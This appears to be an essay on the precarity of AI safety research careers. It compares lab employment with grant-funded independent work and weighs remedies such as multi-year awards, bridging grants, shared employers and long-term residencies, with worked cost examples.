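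Equity can make it expensive to leave a frontier lab. Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned publicly in September 2026. He accused the companies of racing towards superintelligence, Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). He left two months before his equity would have vested, or become his to keep, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Many employees in his position would presumably have waited two months. Unlike someone on a grant, an employee who holds shares also has a financial reason to avoid harming the company.

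Others have left the labs' safety teams. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. In his farewell letter, quoted by The Decoder, he described constant pressure to set aside what matters most. But he also wrote that he had achieved what he hoped to at the company, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 after criticizing OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025).

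These people left over values or strategy, or because they were ready for something else. None is known to have lost a job or income involuntarily, so their departures are not evidence of precarity in the sense used here, though they suggest that people will leave even a permanent job if they lose confidence in their employer. We can't infer from these cases which way most people move, because a public resignation attracts far more attention than a researcher quietly joining a lab.

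Jobs at frontier labs can also be insecure. OpenAI advertises the alignment post as at-will, meaning the company can end the employment at any time, and reserves the right to change base pay. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and its AGI Readiness team that October. In late 2025, Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

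When a lab closes a team, its members may lose their research project but keep their salaries, at least while they look for another team. An independent researcher whose grant ends loses both. Former lab staff also have a much stronger fallback because they have savings and a well-known employer on their CVs. Noncompete clauses can limit this fallback. Fortune reported that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some researchers from joining rival firms for 6 to 12 months.

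### Is a move to a lab a loss for safety?

A researcher who joins a lab's safety team stays in the field, so the disagreement is about whether that person does more good inside the lab or outside it. Critics of such moves worry about the researcher's independence. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. According to the former employee, people then avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. This is one anonymous account of one company, but it describes a pressure that can influence research before anyone rejects a paper.

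Irving's change of mind is better evidence, because he knows both sides. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better at an AI company. He now considers that "a bad take". He thinks that labs favour a fairly narrow set of strategies and that these may not be enough. He attributes the narrowness partly to labs concentrating on what they can do best and partly to groupthink. He was about to found an independent organization when he wrote this, so he has a stake in the argument, but he had also taken his earlier view seriously enough to set technical research aside.

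The case for moving rests on access and influence. Irving accepts that some research is easiest inside a company, such as experiments that need full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the inner workings of the most capable models. Researchers there can also get their results used. An Anthropic fellow developed a way to use only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic says the method became a key part of the protections on its more dangerous models.

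That fellow was not yet a permanent employee, which suggests that a temporary worker with the right contacts can have this kind of influence. According to Anthropic, its fellows mainly use openly available models and public interfaces, so most don't need special access either. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models. But access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more access than academics.

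Outsiders can sometimes get access without changing employer. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes researchers who stay on METR's payroll while working inside frontier labs, where they investigate incidents and test how well the labs monitor their own AI agents. If more labs allowed this, access would be a weaker reason to join one, but the option is open only to people at organizations the labs trust. An independent researcher on a six-month grant is unlikely to be invited.

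Moves to labs could also worsen the shortage of senior supervisors at nonprofits, since several junior colleagues may lose their mentor when one experienced researcher leaves. A participant in the 2023 discussion replied that labs are the best place to train new senior researchers, because former lab staff have founded many of the field's organizations. Paul Christiano, for example, founded the Alignment Research Center after working at OpenAI, and Irving plans to start an organization too. Lab employees can also keep teaching people outside the labs, as researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do as MATS mentors. But the argument holds only if enough people come back, and the rising value of their equity gives them more reason to stay.

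The effect of a move also depends on how easily each employer could replace the person. If a lab would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, it gains little, while a nonprofit that cannot fill the vacancy loses all of that researcher's work. Kidd reports that well-funded employers still struggle to find people who meet their standards. A strong recruit therefore probably adds to a lab's safety work, but the same shortage makes that person hard for a nonprofit to replace.

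The type of work may matter more than either side allows. Experimentalists who need full access to a frontier model lose a lot by staying outside a lab, while theorists gain much less from that access and give up more freedom by joining. In its job advertisement, Anthropic asks for people who prefer collaborative projects to long solo efforts, and it concentrates on a few large projects. For policy specialists, changing employers can change the purpose of the work. A think tank analyst who joins a lab's policy team may gain influence over the company's safety commitments, but will usually have to represent its position to the governments that regulate it.

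## Ways to make the work more secure, and what they cost

A small nonprofit or an individual funder cannot match a lab's equity, but it can offer people more time, more notice and better protection. Each of the five remedies below has a drawback besides its cost.

| Remedy | What it improves | Who pays | Main cost besides money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year personal award | length of term | the funder | fewer people supported at once |
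| Early renewal decision | notice before the money ends | the funder, mostly in staff time | less work to judge |
| Bridging grant | the fallback option | the funder | less time for checks |
| Shared employer | protections, sometimes the right to stay | the funder, or the researcher through lower pay | some control over the project |
| Long-term post | term, protections, right to stay | the host organization's donors | many smaller grants |

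### Multi-year awards to individuals

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gives multi-year awards through its AI2050 programme. In 2025 it awarded 28 fellows more than $18 million over three years, according to Harvard SEAS's *Schmidt Sciences awards early career fellowships* (2025). That averages about $214,000 a year each. The year before, 25 fellows shared up to $12 million over two years (Schmidt Sciences, 2024).

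AI2050 covers the benefits of AI in general, and its 99 fellows are at 42 institutions. Most presumably have a university salary already, so the award does more to secure their research than their income. An independent researcher would gain much more from the same terms, but such awards are rare in AI safety. Vanessa Kosoy's two-year stipend was an exception even at the Long-Term Future Fund.

One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund has considered going much further. Asked in a public question-and-answer session what they would do with $1 billion, the manager guessed that they would pick the 20 people doing the best work on the long-term future and give each at least $10 million to build a team around themselves (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020).

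A long award is less risky if people can end it early. In another discussion, someone suggested telling independent researchers that they could stop at any time and return the remaining money. A manager of the fund thought the fund had done this a few times. This works only if grantees are willing to admit that a project is failing, which is easier for those with a good fallback.

### Twelve people for one year, or four for three

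Suppose a funder has $1.2 million and a person-year costs $100,000. The funder can support twelve people for one year or four people for three years. Both options buy twelve person-years, so the choice depends on who does the work.

Suppose twelve people apply for grants. Four are strong researchers who would each produce one valuable result a year, and the other eight would produce nothing. Supporting all twelve for a year yields four results. Supporting four people for three years yields twelve results if the funder picks the four strong researchers, and four on average if it picks at random. So if there will never be more money, three-year grants do at least as well on average, and better if the funder has any skill at judging applicants.

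One-year grants become more attractive if the funder can renew the successful ones. Keeping the four strong researchers for two more years would cost another $800,000. The funder would then have spent $2 million for 12 results, or six per million dollars.

| Share of people given three-year grants who are strong | Results per $1 million from three-year grants | From one-year grants, never renewed | From one-year grants, with strong researchers renewed |
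|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (random choice) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 100% | 10 | 3.3 | 6 |

Three-year grants do better than renewable one-year grants when at least 60% of the people chosen at the start are strong. If only one in five applicants were strong, the threshold would be about 43%, but to reach it the funder would have to pick strong applicants at more than twice the rate of random selection.

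These figures hold only if a year is enough to tell which researchers are strong, and on slow or risky projects it often isn't. If half of the strong researchers had nothing to show after a year and lost their grants, the funder would get eight results for $1.6 million, or five per million dollars, and the threshold would fall to 50%.

A funder can probably do better than 60% with someone whose last two projects it has followed closely, but not with a stranger who has never done research. This favours short first grants and much longer later ones.

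The example also leaves out the effect on people who turn out not to be strong. With one-year grants, eight of them lose their income after a year, and some will have left a job to take the grant. With three-year grants, most who miss out are rejected before they have given anything up. Longer terms may also attract better applicants, since an engineer with a mortgage is more likely to leave a job for three years of funding than for one.

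### Deciding on renewal early

A funder could promise to decide on renewal four months before a grant ends. This gives an unsuccessful grantee four paid months to find something else, though it doesn't raise the chance of renewal.

Promising a renewal decision four months before a grant ends costs little money, because a renewal costs the same whenever the funder approves it. But the funder would have less evidence to judge by, with only eight months of work on a twelve-month grant and two on a six-month grant, so the promise is of little use without longer terms.

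Funders need enough staff to decide on applications on time. The Long-Term Future Fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, Bergal (2023) wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* as she stepped down as its chair. Most managers spent only 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund. The mean wait across its history was 54 days, well above the median, because a few applications took very long. Bergal concluded that part-time managers find it hard to keep track of individual deadlines. A former manager replied that the fund should hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise.

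A funder that doesn't intend to renew a grant can at least say so at the start. In a call for organizations that give career advice, Coefficient Giving tells applicants to expect grants of one or two years, non-renewable by default. The term is short, but grantees don't have to spend the last few months waiting to hear about renewal.

Final payments to people whose funding isn't renewed, like those the Howard Hughes Medical Institute makes, would have a similar effect. In the example above, three months' pay would cost $25,000 per person.

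### Bridging grants between posts

Funders gave bridging grants in AI safety after FTX collapsed. In November 2022 Nonlinear, a small organization that funds and incubates AI safety projects, offered less than $10,000 to FTX grantees who had lost funding, through a form that took under ten minutes to fill in. For someone paid $100,000 a year, $10,000 covers about five weeks. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spent $753,162 on career transitions for people who had lost FTX money. It didn't guarantee support to everyone affected and planned to apply its usual standard, according to its *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*.

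More recent examples are mostly grants to projects. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists grants by people who each have a budget to spend at their own discretion. In April 2026, one of them gave $150,000 in bridge funding to Lyptus Research, an early-stage safety group in Sydney. In the summer of 2025, three others together gave about $18,000 to keep TransformerLens going. The list also includes $32,000 for one person's three-month move into AI safety and $38,000 for another's "general career support", so individuals can get these grants too if they know whom to ask.

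Coefficient Giving also funds individuals' career development and transitions. People between jobs can apply, but the programme funds plans to enter or advance in the field and does not automatically cover a gap in income.

Bridging grants look expensive if judged only by how many people they retain. In the study of NIH labs, a funding gap made trainees about 6 percentage points more likely to drop out of US employment. If three-month bridges of $25,000 removed that effect completely, giving them to 100 people would cost $2.5 million and retain about six, or more than $400,000 per person. The funder would also get 25 person-years of research, and could count each bridge as the first three months of a later renewal. If 80 of the 100 people won renewals, only the other 20 bridges would be extra spending, and the cost would fall to about $80,000 per person retained.

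This works best for people waiting for a decision that will probably be in their favor. Someone with no likely next post may be no better off after three more months.

### Shared employers

An independent researcher can gain an employer without joining anyone else's project. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor that specializes in AI safety, hires the project's leader as an employee and typically keeps 5% to 10% of the project's income, according to its *FAQs*. The *FAQs* list an independent technical researcher with a grant as one example of a strong candidate. Convergence Analysis offers a similar service, described in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*.

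If a shared employer charges a 5% fee, a funder would need to provide about $128,000 to cover a $100,000 salary with ordinary benefits. If the grant stays the same size, the researcher's salary falls instead. One participant in the Long-Term Future Fund's discussion calculated that a US researcher would take home more from the same grant by being self-employed and buying insurance. A shared employer is therefore worth the cost mainly for people who need things they can't easily buy alone, such as unemployment insurance.

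The researcher also gives up some control. According to *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a sponsor's rules can slow decisions and restrict hiring, travel and financial management. Policy workers face further limits because Ashgro, as a US charity, cannot support election candidates and can do only limited work to influence legislation.

In theory, a shared employer could also sponsor visas. In an online discussion, one person suggested that a single organization could be "the visa people" for the whole field, and another thought fiscal sponsors might take this on. Ashgro's FAQ doesn't mention visas. Ashgro can work with projects in most countries, but that mostly helps people who stay in their own country.

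A shared employer could also keep paying people between grants by pooling a reserve. Suppose it employs 20 researchers at $100,000 each, and four of them have a three-month gap every year. Covering those gaps costs $100,000 a year, or 5% of everyone's pay. A reserve that size would protect individuals who have bad luck, but it would do little if funding fell across the field. If a funder like FTX collapsed and all 20 researchers lost their grants at once, the reserve would cover their salaries for less than three weeks.

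### Long-term posts for independent researchers

In the 2022 online discussion of life on grants, the person who had asked about job security suggested that an organization similar to Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, could offer people "EA Tenure" to pursue independent projects.

The MATS Residency comes closest to this in AI safety. Its Anchor track is for independent researchers who want a long time horizon and can't find an obvious home for their work. When it launched in August 2026, MATS described it as a two-year staff role, but its *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* gives the length as one to two years. Applicants don't need a PhD, but they need two referees who have supervised or evaluated their work, according to MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*.

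MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes a residency in which researchers choose their own direction and get health insurance, a pension scheme, computing without a preset cap and up to $25,000 towards relocation. They must spend at least a third of their time in one of MATS's offices in London, Berkeley or Washington. Advisers review their progress about every 12 weeks, with a larger review after a year that MATS presents as feedback to guide the next 12 months rather than a decision on whether to keep paying them. Residents also get four to eight weeks of support after they leave.

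This reduces almost every element of precarity for the people who get in. But salaries alone for 30 residents would cost between $4.7 million and $8.6 million a year. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants with $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Residents would also still have to find another post after two years at most, and no AI safety organization appears to offer independent researchers anything like tenure.

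Such programmes can also disappear. Constellation, the Berkeley research centre, used to advertise a year-long salaried residency for self-directed work, according to its *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*. Its current list, *Finding, connecting, and supporting top talent in AI safety*, no longer includes the residency, and the funded programmes on the list last three to six months.

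An endowment could make a post permanent. If an investment fund can safely pay out 4% a year, a salary of $100,000 requires $2.5 million, more than twice the whole budget in the twelve-or-four example. In 2020 Adam Gleave, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, thought endowments could help organizations plan further ahead. He also warned that some organizations benefit from being accountable to donors, and that too much money can attract the wrong people. A donor who expects AI to transform research within ten years also has less reason to fund a permanent post.

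### Britain's four-year rule

Governments can give workers more security by law. Under a UK rule that first took effect in 2006, someone who has worked for the same employer for four years on successive fixed-term contracts normally becomes a permanent employee, unless the employer can justify another fixed term. In a case that the researcher Andrew Ball brought against the University of Aberdeen, an employment tribunal ruled in 2008 that temporary research funding does not always count as a justification.

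Permanent status offers less security than it sounds, because a university can still make a permanent researcher redundant when a grant ends, as long as it follows a fair procedure and considers other work for them. Some universities write the funding end date into the permanent contract. Official staff figures still show roughly two-thirds of research-only academics on fixed-term contracts. That figure does not measure the effect of the four-year rule, because many of these people have not yet worked that long, but fixed-term research jobs are clearly still common despite the rule.

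A deadline like this can also encourage employers to let people go just before it. Japan gives researchers a similar right after ten years. The research institute RIKEN drew protests and lawsuits when it ended contracts as the first deadline approached in 2023.

The British rule would do little for most grant-funded workers in AI safety. An independent researcher has no employer, and someone who moves between fellowships at different organizations starts again each time. The rule could help people who stay with one shared employer through a series of grants, but that employer would then need money for redundancies, so it might charge higher fees.

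### Why funders keep terms short

One reason funders offer short grants is to test whether a person suits the work. Gleave said in 2020 that the Long-Term Future Fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail, and so set a higher bar for renewals. He added that most employers avoid risky hires because firing people damages morale. A period of independent work gives people who seem risky to hire something to show an employer.

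Gleave was less keen on people working independently for many years. He expected organizations to grow by 10% to 30% a year, and thought this growth would probably overtake the supply of new talent within three to seven years. He saw short grants as a way to support people until then. Six years later, many short grants have ended, but a single post can still draw hundreds of applications.

A participant in the same discussion replied that entry-level jobs were so competitive that failing to get one was weak evidence about a person's ability. They also noted that the founders of the existing safety organizations had no AI safety mentors. Bergal and Gleave largely agreed about the competition. In any case, the need to test whether someone suits the work justifies a short first grant much better than a short third one.

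Limited money and staff were another reason. Oliver Habryka pointed out that giving three organizations $500,000 a year would use up almost all the fund's budget at the time. He thought its quick evaluations suited small grants, but not large, continuing ones. He also accepted that the process created unnecessary uncertainty, and he was trying to predict which projects could win long-term support from other funders.

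Priorities in AI safety also change fast. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh lists past commitments among the things that make it hard for grantmakers to change direction quickly. Funders can reduce this problem by committing to a person and letting them change topics, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. But a theorist may not be able to switch to whatever becomes urgent next year, so the funder still bears some of the risk.

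The newest reason to keep grants short is the belief that much more money will soon arrive. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. If that is right, paying now for the third year of someone's work uses scarce money on something that will be easy to fund later. A funder could instead support three people for one year each and expect others to fund them after that.

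A forecast about total giving, though, gives a grantee much less security than a contract, because the new donors may prefer other topics or large organizations. In arguing for spending early, EA Funds quotes Coefficient Giving's warning that future funding is "far from guaranteed". In the month FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most of its grantmaking on long-term risks but honoured its existing commitments, so people with signed multi-year grants were much safer than those about to apply.

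A funder that expects more money to become available could promise to cover years two and three of a grant only if nobody else does. If there is an 80% chance that another donor will take over, a guarantee of $200,000 costs $40,000 on average. But the guarantees would tend to come due together. In a good year almost no one would need them, but after a crash the funder might owe $200,000 to every grantee just as its own assets had fallen. It would have to hold much more than the average cost in reserve, in something other than shares in AI companies.
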